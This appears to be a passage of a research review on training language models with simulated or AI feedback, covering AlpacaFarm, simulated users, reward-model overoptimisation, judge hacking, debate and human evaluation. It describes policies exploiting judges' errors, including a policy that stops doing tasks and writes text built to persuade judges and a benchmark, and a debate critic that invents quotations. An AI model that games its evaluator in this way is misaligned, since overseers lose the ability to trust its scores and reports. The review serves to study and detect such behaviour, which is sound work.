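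The two models trained without preference labels swap ranks in the table. People preferred the one trained on fewer examples, while the simulated raters preferred the one trained on more. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the difference may be due to chance.

The only other mismatch was between PPO and ChatGPT. Simulated raters put ChatGPT far ahead, 61.4% to 46.8%, while people put PPO slightly ahead, 55.1% to 52.9%. The two comparisons used different PPO models, one trained on simulated labels and the other on human labels. The simulated raters may also have been biased toward ChatGPT, because Dubois and colleagues found that such raters prefer answers from the model they run on.

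Only four of the six models in the table used preference labels. They came out in the same order both times, which would happen by chance 1 time in 24. This is encouraging, but it's a small test for a tool that researchers might use to compare dozens of methods.

The simulation was more reliable for ranking the methods than for estimating the size of their effects. PPO improved on the starting model by 10.1 points in simulation and 10.8 with people, while expert iteration gained 5.2 points in simulation but only 1.4 with people. Fine-tuning on winning answers made no difference in simulation but lost 6.4 points with people, so a researcher relying on the simulation alone would have missed the harm.

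Training settings did not carry over from simulated to human labels. The best value of β, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, was 0.002 with simulated labels and 0.02 with human ones, because the reward models trained on each gave scores on different scales. Someone who picks a method in simulation still has to tune it on human labels.

### What the random flips contribute

The label flips matter most for detecting overoptimisation, in which further training against an imperfect reward model keeps raising a model's score while its answers get worse. When people supplied the labels and judged the results, win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued. The noisy simulator produced the same pattern. But when a single consistent GPT-4 judge did both jobs, win rates never fell, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, although people had ranked PPO higher. A researcher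 who relied on this judge would have chosen the wrong method and trained for too long.

Dubois and colleagues then tested which part of the simulator caused the decline. With 13 annotators and no flips, win rates kept rising. With one GPT-4 judge and flips, they seemed to fall, though the decline was strongest when 13 annotators and flips were combined. The researchers chose a 25% flip rate because it was the lowest of several they tried that produced overoptimisation.

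The researchers knew that overoptimisation happened with human labels, and they added noise to the simulator until it happened there too. The noise makes the simulator more useful for studying the problem, but the match isn't independent evidence that the simulator behaves like people.

### Why the more realistic simulator trained a worse model

Dubois and colleagues also asked people to judge models trained on simulated labels, to see whether a team could release such a model without collecting human labels. Against Davinci003, people gave these win rates:

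| | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO with human labels | 55% |
| PPO with the consistent GPT-4 judge | 50% |
| Starting model | 44% |
| PPO with the realistic simulator | 43% |

The less realistic judge trained the better model, even though it was worse for research. Training with the realistic simulator raised scores from the simulated raters by 10 points, but human raters saw no improvement.

The random flips probably explain much of this. They cut the simulated annotators' agreement with people from 65% of pairs to 57.5%, which halved their margin over guessing from 15 points to 7.5. With half the margin, learning the same preference takes about four times as many labels, so 10,000 noisy labels are worth roughly 2,500 without the added noise. The consistent judge applies the same preferences in every label, so its reward model can learn them from far fewer examples.

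Noise can't be the whole explanation, because human labels are noisy too and produced the best model. The realistic simulator was somewhat noisier than people. Its noise was probably also less useful, since people presumably disagree mostly about close pairs, while a random flip is just as likely to reverse an obvious choice. (Nguyen and colleagues avoided this by making their simulated noise depend on translation quality.) People recruited for the same project also judged the results, so the model trained on human labels had probably learned the tastes of the people judging it.

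Dubois and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between how faithful a simulator is and how good a model it trains. Their evidence is only one model trained with each simulator. If people judged every model on all 805 instructions, the 7-point gap between the two simulators is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 5-point gap between the consistent judge and human labels is only borderline statistically significant.

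All of these experiments used short, simple instructions and raters much stronger than the model being trained. The raters and the LLaMA model are now long out of date, but the gap in strength between rater and model matters more today. A university lab can still use a leading model to simulate raters for a small one, while a company training the strongest model available has no stronger model to use.

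### A reward model as the simulated rater

Another way to imitate inconsistent raters is to draw choices at random from a reward model. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* to test a method for learning from fewer labels. Their simulator is a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It scores both answers, uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the scores into a probability of choosing each answer, and picks one at random with those probabilities. It picks the lower-scoring answer 27% of the time when the scores are 1 point apart, but less than 2% of the time when they are 4 points apart. Unlike AlpacaFarm's flips, this noise mostly affects pairs with similar scores.

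In the method they tested, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model writes 16 answers to each prompt. The method's own reward model makes 100 slightly different predictions about which answer in each pair a rater would choose, and the rater is given the pair on which these predictions vary most. For a question about whether a comment was positive or negative, the rater would compare "positive" with "Neutral." rather than "Positive." with "Positive sentiment.", because a choice between the last two would provide almost no information. After each batch of 64 choices, the method updates both the reward model and the policy.

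With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched the win rate of ordinary RLHF, which used 200,000 choices, all between answers from the starting model. Asghari and colleagues project that a million choices with this method would match a billion with ordinary RLHF.

They report no check of these conclusions with people. The simulator made every choice in training and also calculated every win rate, so a model that learned to exploit its errors would appear to improve. The thousandfold figure is not even a simulated result, because it comes from extending fitted curves far beyond the 200,000 training prompts. The formula for those curves,

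win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of choices and a and b are fitted constants, assumes that the win rate approaches 100% as choices accumulate. Real people have different tastes, so even an excellent model would probably lose some comparisons however many labels it learned from.

The test also favors the method because the method's reward model and the simulator both use the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula assumes that one score per answer explains all choices, and the simulated raters satisfy that assumption by construction. With human raters, many of the pairs that are hardest to predict may be ones on which two groups want different things. Asking about more of these pairs would not settle which answer is better.

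Asghari and colleagues argue that the results are likely to carry over to people because the simulator is much larger than the models in training, so its choices are too complex for them to copy easily. All the methods also used the same simulator, and earlier research found that collecting labels on a model's latest answers works better than using a fixed set. The new method may well need fewer human labels than ordinary RLHF. It is much less certain that it needs only a tenth as many, because the size of some gains carried over poorly from AlpacaFarm to people.

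### Simulated users in long conversations

The simulated raters described so far only compared finished answers. To train or test a model on whole conversations, researchers also need to simulate the user's messages.

A model that judges answers well can still be bad at behaving like a user. In *AutoSim* (2026), a language model playing someone searching for information agreed with human assessors about which results were relevant, but its messages averaged 37.5 words, compared with 12.8 for real users. Better prompts changed the average length, but a classifier could still easily tell the simulated sessions from real ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a large gap between real users and 24 simulated ones in coding and writing tasks.

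Such differences can change the result of a test. τ-bench measures how well an AI agent handles customer-service requests, such as changing a flight, and normally uses a language model as the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer instead, on 165 tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. The simulated customers gave all their details at once, stayed polite and rarely complained. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically.

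Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing only the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also chose 18 shopping tasks on which the agent succeeded half the time on average with simulated customers. With people in the United States it succeeded 45.2% of the time, which is fairly close, but the simulated results were far off on individual tasks. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks it had failed in all five simulated attempts, and with only 39.0% on those where it had succeeded in three of the five. Some of these errors are probably due to luck, because five attempts are too few to measure a task's difficulty well.

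The errors also varied with the users' dialect. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated success rates were off by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A team that tested only with simulated customers would not have known that its agent succeeded less often with the second group.

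*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) provides the most favourable evidence. The researchers collected 909 conversations in which people worked with one of nine assistants on a maths problem or a piece of writing, then rated the assistant. GPT-4o rated the same assistants in conversations with simulated users. When the simulated users were given simple prompts, the rank correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and people's ratings was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for writing. Adding profiles of real users, which described habits such as writing short messages or pushing back on suggestions, raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. The simulated evaluation cost less than 3% as much as the human study.

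These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The profiles came from the same conversations whose ratings the simulation had to match, and the researchers reported results for the best kind of profile for each task. In the writing task, people also rated all but two weak assistants about equally, so a simulator could do well by spotting those two, even if it couldn't choose between two good assistants.

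While the studies above used simulated users for evaluation, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used them for training in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of the same small assistant in conversation with different simulated users, while the same two AI judges scored the conversations. One simulated user was a language model prompted to act like a person, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Then 283 people used the assistants for writing tasks and compared the assistants' answers.

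The assistant trained with the prompted user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, so people saw essentially no improvement. The one trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1%. The problem didn't show in the first assistant's training scores, which rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 with the prompted user. But it scored only 72.9 with the fine-tuned user, compared with 82.5 for the assistant trained with that user. Testing an assistant with a simulated user it hasn't trained with can therefore give an inexpensive warning before a study with people.

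Suh and colleagues found that training with the more realistic simulator produced the better model, the opposite of what Dubois and colleagues found. The results probably differ because the simulators were made realistic in different ways. In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues added random errors to the labels, from which the model could learn nothing. Suh and colleagues made the users' messages more realistic and did not change the scoring, so the assistant practised on the kind of vague or incomplete requests that people send.

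A simulator fine-tuned on real messages can still be unrealistic in other settings. Zhou and colleagues tested UserLM-8B, which other researchers had also trained on users' messages from WildChat, as a τ-bench customer. It scored 62.0 on their 100-point index of how closely simulators resemble people, compared with 76.0 for the best prompted model and 92.7 for people compared with one another. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. A company that wants to simulate its customers would probably need records of its own customers' conversations.

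## When training exploits the judge's errors

Every judge and reward model rates some answers too highly. A policy can therefore raise its training score by writing better answers or by writing more of the overrated ones, and the score does not show which happened.

Suppose a policy writes two answers to the same prompt. One deserves a 6 and gets a 6. The other deserves a 4, but the judge gives it a 7 because it sounds confident. Training then makes the confident answer more likely. This may matter little at first, while the policy still has plenty of room for real improvement. As that room shrinks, overrated answers become the easiest remaining source of reward, and true quality can fall while the score keeps rising. Dubois and colleagues saw this overoptimisation in AlpacaFarm. Researchers often call exploiting the judge's errors in this way reward hacking.

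### Choosing the best of n answers

Measuring overoptimisation requires the true quality of a very large number of answers, and asking people to judge them all would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated a large reward model's scores as the true quality. This "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised against one of these smaller models and measured how the gold score changed.

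The simplest way to optimise is to keep the best of n answers by the small reward model's score, as AlpacaFarm did with n = 1,024. A larger n puts more pressure on the reward model. It also moves the chosen answers further from what the policy would normally write, by a KL divergence of

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If d is the square root of this KL, the gold score, measured from the starting model's average, closely follows

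true reward = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. Both depend on the reward model. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true reward is zero at d = 0 and d = 4 and peaks at d = 2. That peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 148 answers, since log 148 − 147/148 is 4.00, the square of d.

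| Answers to choose from | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from 10. With about 24 million, the chosen answer would be no better than a random one, even though the score the small reward model gave it would keep rising as the number of answers grew.

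Gao and colleagues proposed the formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, d(α − β log d), and the policy had to move much further in KL for the same gain or loss. A KL limit that is safe for best-of-n selection therefore can't be carried over to reinforcement learning.

They also tested the usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In their setup, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from that model, with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

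Random noise in the reward model can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an unrelated error, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, an answer that scores 3 points above the mean is then 1.5 points better, so higher-scoring answers are still better, though by less than their scores suggest. For quality to fall, the errors have to get worse at the extremes. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to reward length, and keeps rewarding it even when extra words no longer help.

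Larger reward models did better, and so did more labels, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly improved on guessing. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much more labels can help. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL that the policy may spend, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

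√min(log M, K)

If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. The formula also suggests that the KL limit should grow with log M, so doubling the number of labels justifies about 0.7 more KL. A looser limit would let the policy exploit what the reward model hasn't learned, and a tighter one would waste labels.

Aouad and colleagues tested the part about labels with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The slow growth is therefore more certain than its exact form.

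Both studies treat the labels as correct, or as correct apart from random noise, and measure the errors a reward model makes in learning from them. AI feedback adds the judge's own errors, which more labels do not remove. Gao and colleagues caution that their law may no longer hold once policies are capable enough to manipulate the reward model.

Overoptimisation also occurs in training without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits models trained directly on preference labels, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for response length in the training objective did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

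### A policy that satisfied both judges

The Meta study of reasoning judges described earlier used Gao and colleagues' design, with gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard. Liu and colleagues trained three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) on about 117,000 instructions against their Qwen3 judges, which had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. At intervals, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 other instructions.

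Judges that scored without reasoning failed as one would expect from Gao and colleagues' law. Most policies eventually got the highest possible score, 9, from the judge used to train them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then dropped sharply. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the drop, but even the 14B judge did not prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b went on rising. Agreement with gpt-oss-120b, measured before policy training, had not predicted this difference:

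| Judge | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | Policies' final scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on scores only | 0.860 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, also trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 0.859 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, also trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 0.893 | High |

Training with the judge that had the highest agreement in the table produced poor policies, while training with one of the two lowest-agreement judges produced policies that gpt-oss-120b rated highly. A team that chose its judge by agreement rate would have picked the wrong one, assuming high scores from gpt-oss-120b meant good answers.

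Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge had stopped doing the tasks and instead wrote text designed to persuade a judge that its answer deserved a high score. It used the same strategy in all 100 examples they inspected. The problem could not be seen from the scores, because both the training score and the gold score, which was supposed to be the independent check, were high.

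The public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2 didn't reveal the problem either. It uses a judge model to compare a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. On its creative-writing questions, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy won 89.6% of comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. That put this small model ahead of Gemini 2.5, which scored 85.2%. The strategy worked even though GPT-4.1 comes from a different model family than the Qwen judge used in training, compared pairs of answers instead of scoring single ones, and judged answers to different questions.

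Manipulating the judge did not work equally well everywhere. The same policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts, and the policies built on Qwen models did not reach comparable results. But another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, also manipulated the judge and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts.

Liu and colleagues had seen manipulative answers in early experiments, so they had already included a rule against them in the judging prompt. After finding this strategy, they rewrote the prompt to target it specifically, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

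In the table, only the judges trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning produced policies that gpt-oss-120b rated highly. One possible explanation is that these judges copied its weaknesses along with its standards. In that case, a policy that exploited the small judge's weaknesses would also have exploited the large judge's. The experiment doesn't prove this, but it gives a reason to be wary of checking a policy with the model whose reasoning was used to train its judge.

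### What sets the pace

Training can only reinforce an error that the policy triggers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tests this directly with a judge built to accept any answer that left out the usual box around the final result. In the main test, the policy began to exploit this flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. An "unseeded" policy trained against the same judge wrote only 5 such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the flaw.

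This may explain why exploitation can start suddenly. In Liu and colleagues' runs with reasoning judges, the gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed quickly, probably because the policies had found a strategy that worked. A team that stopped at step 600 and found no exploitation would have had little evidence about whether it would appear by step 1,100.

Once a policy finds a judge's errors, how fast and how far it exploits them could depend on the judge's own ability or on how much more capable the judge is than the policy. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate these explanations by training Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, against judges from several families. Each judge was given the problem and the policy's solution, but no reference answer, and assessed whether the final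 answer was correct. The study covered 12 combinations of policy and judge, with two to four runs of each.

For the smaller policy, which started with 33% of test problems correct, the Qwen2.5 judges gave these results:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | In steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |

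In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge accepted this solution. Most of the exploits Wang read were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake like this one.

Across all 12 combinations, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training ended up accepting fewer wrong answers relative to where they began (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Size alone predicted this poorly across model families. The 7B Qwen judge came to accept 37% of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected, compared with 67% for an 8B Llama and 85% for a 7B OLMo-2.

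The size gap between judge and policy was a weaker explanation for how quickly the policy exploited the judge. The 0.5B policy reached the main threshold for exploiting its 3B judge 3.5 times sooner than the 1.5B policy did with its 7B judge, even though the first gap was wider (the judge was 6.3 times as large as the policy, compared with 4.9 times). This suggests that the judge's own ability matters more, but with 12 combinations Wang could not separate the two explanations statistically. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, too, a 6B policy overoptimised no more than a 1.2B one.

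Wang found that a judge's initial accuracy predicts the damage, which seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that agreement doesn't. The difference may come from the judges. Wang used general-purpose models of very unequal ability, whereas Liu and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on the same gold scores until they all looked good. Accuracy on ordinary answers can probably rule out a bad judge, but it can't distinguish between good ones.

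*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes another GSM8K experiment, which trained models by self-play on the verdicts of a judge that had no reference answer. For a 4B model, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Of the 4B, 8B and 14B judges, the 8B judge accepted the fewest wrong answers at the start (44%) and the most at the end (93%). When the researchers used the same algorithm and data but rewarded matches with the correct answer, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's errors did not grow. The inflation therefore came from optimising against the judge rather than from training itself.

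All of this evidence comes from small models and easy problems. According to Wang, the self-play models worked with their reasoning suppressed, and his own judges gave one-word answers. Claude Opus 5.5 ran all of Wang's computations and prepared the paper under his direction, so independent replication would be especially welcome.

### Debate as a remedy

If a judge overlooks errors, another model could point them out. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using maths problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training.

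In debate training, the policy acts as both a solver, which writes a solution, and a critic, which reads the solution and argues that it is wrong. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the solver, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so each gains only at the other's expense. Kenton and colleagues compared this with ordinary training, in which the judge sees only the solution. They used the correct answers only for measurement, except in a third set of runs that rewarded correct answers directly and showed roughly how much improvement was possible.

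| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers, but that is only 2 points. The more important result is that with a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for the rest of training. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak while the score kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less and less reliable. Staying near the peak is useful because a team that has no correct answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

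The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for verbose arguments. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and longer, and it soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of 50 to 150 words, enforced by a penalty. They think that without some such restriction, debate training probably leads to exploitation of the judge by default. But a critic may be unable to explain a subtle error in 100 words, so the limit could also hide problems from the judge.

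To test a weaker judge, they switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words. Exploitation came faster when the weakened judge worked alone. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more, raising accuracy almost to the level of the normal judge with a critic. This doesn't settle Wang's question, because weakening the judge also changes the gap between judge and policy. But in the transcripts, the critic often bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution, and the solver responded with capital letters and accusations.

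Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic on the correct answers, using a fixed set of solutions. The critic became good at recognising wrong solutions, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. Since the critic's knowledge was apparently not the main obstacle, the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy to learn from.

Other changes did not help. The solver exploited the judge faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions than when it saw only one. When the solver had to write in numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. Debating a critic that did not learn alongside the solver worked no better than having no critic.

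Debate is the most promising remedy in these studies, but the evidence covers only problems with a single correct answer. On a question of taste or values, a critic can't point to an arithmetic error, and a persuasive objection may be hard to tell from a good one. Debate also took more training steps to reach peak performance, partly because only half of each batch trained the solver. Kenton and colleagues mention a concurrent study with a similar setup in which accuracy rose but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. They suspect that study's problems were too easy for the models.

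### Signs to watch

The clearest warning is a training score that keeps rising while an independent score stalls or falls. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* uses a rule that a team could copy. At every tenth training step, the policy writes 200 answers. Exploitation of a given kind counts as having begun when the share of answers that are both wrong and accepted is at least 5 percentage points above its starting level twice in a row. The rule compares against the starting level because a judge's original mistakes aren't evidence of exploitation. It requires two readings because 5 points is only 10 answers, so a single rise could be chance. The rule can only be used if a person or another system can identify which answers are wrong.

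If the independent score comes from a second judge, this sign fails when both judges make the same error. Liu and colleagues' policy improved its scores with both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b, then also scored well with GPT-4.1. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* likewise reports a blind spot that judges of different families and sizes share. But judges don't share every error. Wang took wrong answers from his runs with Qwen judges and gave them to a 3B Llama judge, which accepted few of the answers that had got past the smallest Qwen judge and only some of those that had got past the larger two. Disagreement between two judges is therefore good evidence of a problem, but they may agree either because the answers are good or because both judges are wrong.

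Measuring accuracy only on samples written during training can overstate how much a policy has learned. In Wang's runs, the 0.5B policy trained with the 3B judge got 24% of its samples right in the first ten steps and 39% at its best. On new problems at step 50, the accuracy of its random samples had risen by 13 points, but accuracy had barely changed when the policy always used its most probable next word. Training had mostly raised the probability of the answers that were already most likely.

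Growing output length is easy to track without a judge. It is a good sign of padding and would have exposed Kenton and colleagues' critic at once, but it does not help detect fluent wrong answers. In the one combination where Wang reports lengths, the wrong answers that exploited the judge averaged 186 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 183 for the others. Penalising length also removes this warning sign, though the model may still be exploiting the judge.

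When judges share an error, increasingly uniform outputs are a better sign of exploitation, because anyone can see the repetition without knowing how good the answers are. All 100 outputs that Liu and colleagues read followed one strategy. When Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic were 30% complete, about 90% of solutions contained the same kind of text aimed at the judge. Almost all did by 60%. The judge's replies also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as its checking became more superficial. A team can count repeated phrases, openings and formats at each checkpoint and track the length of the judge's explanations. Some uniformity is harmless, however. Wang's policies changed how they marked their final answers, which made their outputs look alike without making them wrong.

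None of these counts replaces reading a random sample of outputs, including some from late in training. If 3% of answers contain a trick, a sample of 100 will include at least one about 95% of the time. Most readers would notice a strategy as blatant as the one Liu and colleagues found, but they would have to add up 5, 8 and 28 to notice the problem in the solution about Randy's pictures.

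## Why studies that train on simulated feedback still ask people

Researchers who train a model on feedback from a program often finish by showing the model's outputs to people. In their survey of 95 papers on human preferences and values in language models, Kirk and colleagues write that even when the feedback was indirect or simulated, researchers "usually conduct a human evaluation stage".

Kirk and colleagues don't give a count. Their remark, in an appendix, cites three studies published between 2020 and 2022, all of which trained versions of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Two came from the same group at Dartmouth College. Kirk and colleagues also stopped collecting papers by keyword in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, and practice has varied since. Suh and colleagues had people compare the assistants they trained, while Asghari and colleagues relied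 entirely on their simulator.

The survey reports the practice of human evaluation without arguing for it, and some researchers may follow it only because reviewers expect it. Two of the three studies contain evidence for a better reason, because they published people's judgments next to scores from the program that supplied the reward.

### What people found in the three studies

In *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) tried to get GPT-2 to write fewer descriptions of behaviour that breaks social norms, such as crime or rudeness. The reward came from a classifier, a program that labels a sentence as normative or non-normative. The original classifier learned the difference from *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant never does. Peng and colleagues adapted or retrained it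 for each kind of story. During training, GPT-2 read a sentence from a story and wrote the next one. If the classifier labelled the new sentence non-normative, the training penalty went up, which made similar sentences less likely.

Seventy crowdworkers then labelled sentences that the model had written before and after this training. Each sentence got at least three labels, and the majority decided. Peng and colleagues ran the same experiment with classifiers for toxic and for negative text. In those runs they first made the problem worse on purpose, by training GPT-2 on text that was entirely or half toxic or negative. The share of unwanted sentences changed as follows:

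| Text | According to the classifier | According to people |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday stories | 64.2% → 26.4% | 58.5% → 22.6% |
| Plots from popular fiction | 81.3% → 59.2% | 72.9% → 53.1% |
| Science fiction | 35.1% → 15.8% | 26.6% → 18.3% |
| Toxic (model first trained on toxic text) | 59.0% → 27.8% | 57.0% → 30.7% |
| Toxic (half toxic) | 37.9% → 24.8% | 33.0% → 28.8% |
| Negative (model first trained on negative text) | 71.1% → 45.4% | 76.3% → 42.3% |
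| Negative (half negative) | 44.3% → 35.1% | 36.1% → 29.9% |

People confirmed the direction of all seven changes, but in six, the classifier measured a larger drop in percentage points than people did. Some of these differences are small, and the first two rows are based on only 50 sentences per model, but two of the differences would change what a reader concludes.

On science fiction, with 300 sentences, the share of non-normative text fell by 19.3 points according to the classifier and by 8.3 according to people. The classifier's share was 8.5 points higher than people's before training and 2.5 points lower afterwards. On half-toxic text, with 200 sentences, the classifier's drop of 13.1 points is unlikely to be chance, but the 4.3-point drop that people saw easily could be. With only the classifier's results, Peng and colleagues would have had good reason to report a clear success on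 the half-toxic text.

The researchers had also tested the classifiers on GPT-2's sentences before this training. The science-fiction classifier agreed with the majority of crowdworkers 82% of the time, so the test did not reveal that this classifier would later make the improvement look more than twice as large as it was.

In an earlier study, *Mitigating Political Bias in Language Models through Reinforced Calibration*, the Dartmouth group (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) tried to make GPT-2 less politically biased. They looked at bias connected with gender, location and topic, and took the reward from either a classifier or word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. They also asked crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, about the political bias of the texts. Bias fell both on the researchers' own metrics and in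 the crowdworkers' judgment, and the texts remained readable and coherent.

Here people's answers mattered because, as Kirk and colleagues describe it, the researchers had compiled word lists to measure the bias. A text can avoid every word on such a list and still favour a party, for example by mentioning only its opponent's scandals. A person could notice this, but a score based on the words might not. (Newer work on the problem, such as *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), uses language models as judges to supply the reward.)

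In the group's next study, *Aligning Generative Language Models with Human Values*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) taught GPT-2 to respect a human value such as morality. They started from datasets of good and bad examples, such as a friend who helps a man in a wheelchair get to the airport and one who stays home to watch television. They trained a classifier to tell the good from the bad, then used it as the reward in a method they named SENSEI. The same classifier scored the finished models.

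In addition, 210 crowdworkers rated texts on a seven-point scale for how well they fitted the value, how much they read like human writing, and overall quality. For morality, the two sets of results were:

| Training method | Texts the classifier accepted as moral | People's rating for morality (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on all examples | 55.8% | 4.77 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples only | 60.4% | 5.22 |
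| DialoGPT, which writes several answers and picks one | 75.3% | 4.81 |
| SENSEI | 93.5% | 5.25 |

According to the classifier, SENSEI was 33 points better than simply leaving out the bad examples. People rated the two methods almost the same. SENSEI did beat fine-tuning on all examples by a statistically significant margin, on this value and on the two others in the study, so the claim that it improved on ordinary training holds up. But a team that saw only the classifier's column would have thought reinforcement learning was essential, when a much simpler method did about as well. (On avoiding toxic language SENSEI's lead over that method was larger, 5.61 to 5.25.)

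Exploitation of the classifier can't explain all the results in the table. DialoGPT was not trained against this classifier, yet it did much better than fine-tuning on good examples according to the classifier and much worse according to people's ratings. The classifier was apparently only a rough guide to people's opinions even before anyone optimised against it. Its F1 score was 95.3 out of 100 on the morality dataset, but the models' responses differed from the text in that dataset.

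### The argument for an independent check

The case for asking people can be set out in four steps:

1. The researchers claim that people will find the trained model's outputs better in some respect.
2. The score they used in training is a stand-in for people's judgment, and it is wrong about some outputs.
3. Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those that score highly by mistake.
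4. The score will therefore tend to rise whether or not people would find the outputs better, so a rise can't confirm the claim.

Some invented numbers show how little a rising score is worth. Suppose that before the evaluation we think there is a 50% chance that people would find the new model better. Training nearly always raises the score it optimises, say 99% of the time if the model has improved and 95% of the time if it hasn't. When we see the score rise, our estimate moves from 50% to

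0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) = 51%

Now suppose that a human evaluation of some fixed size favours a better model 80% of the time, and a model that is no better 5% of the time. If people favour the new model, our estimate moves to

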